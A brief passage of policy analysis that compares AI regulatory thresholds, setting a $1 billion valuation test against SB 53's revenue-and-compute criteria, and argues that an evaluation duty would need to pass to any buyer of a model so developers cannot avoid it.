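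Google and Meta would then face the same delay as Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company could avoid it by giving up PBC status or moving to Texas. A size threshold based on a $1 billion valuation would catch many start-ups that only build products on other companies' models, while SB 53's combination of revenue and computing more closely matches the companies that train the most powerful models. The duty would also have to pass to any buyer of a model, or a developer could avoid the evaluation by transferring the model to a smaller firm just before release.
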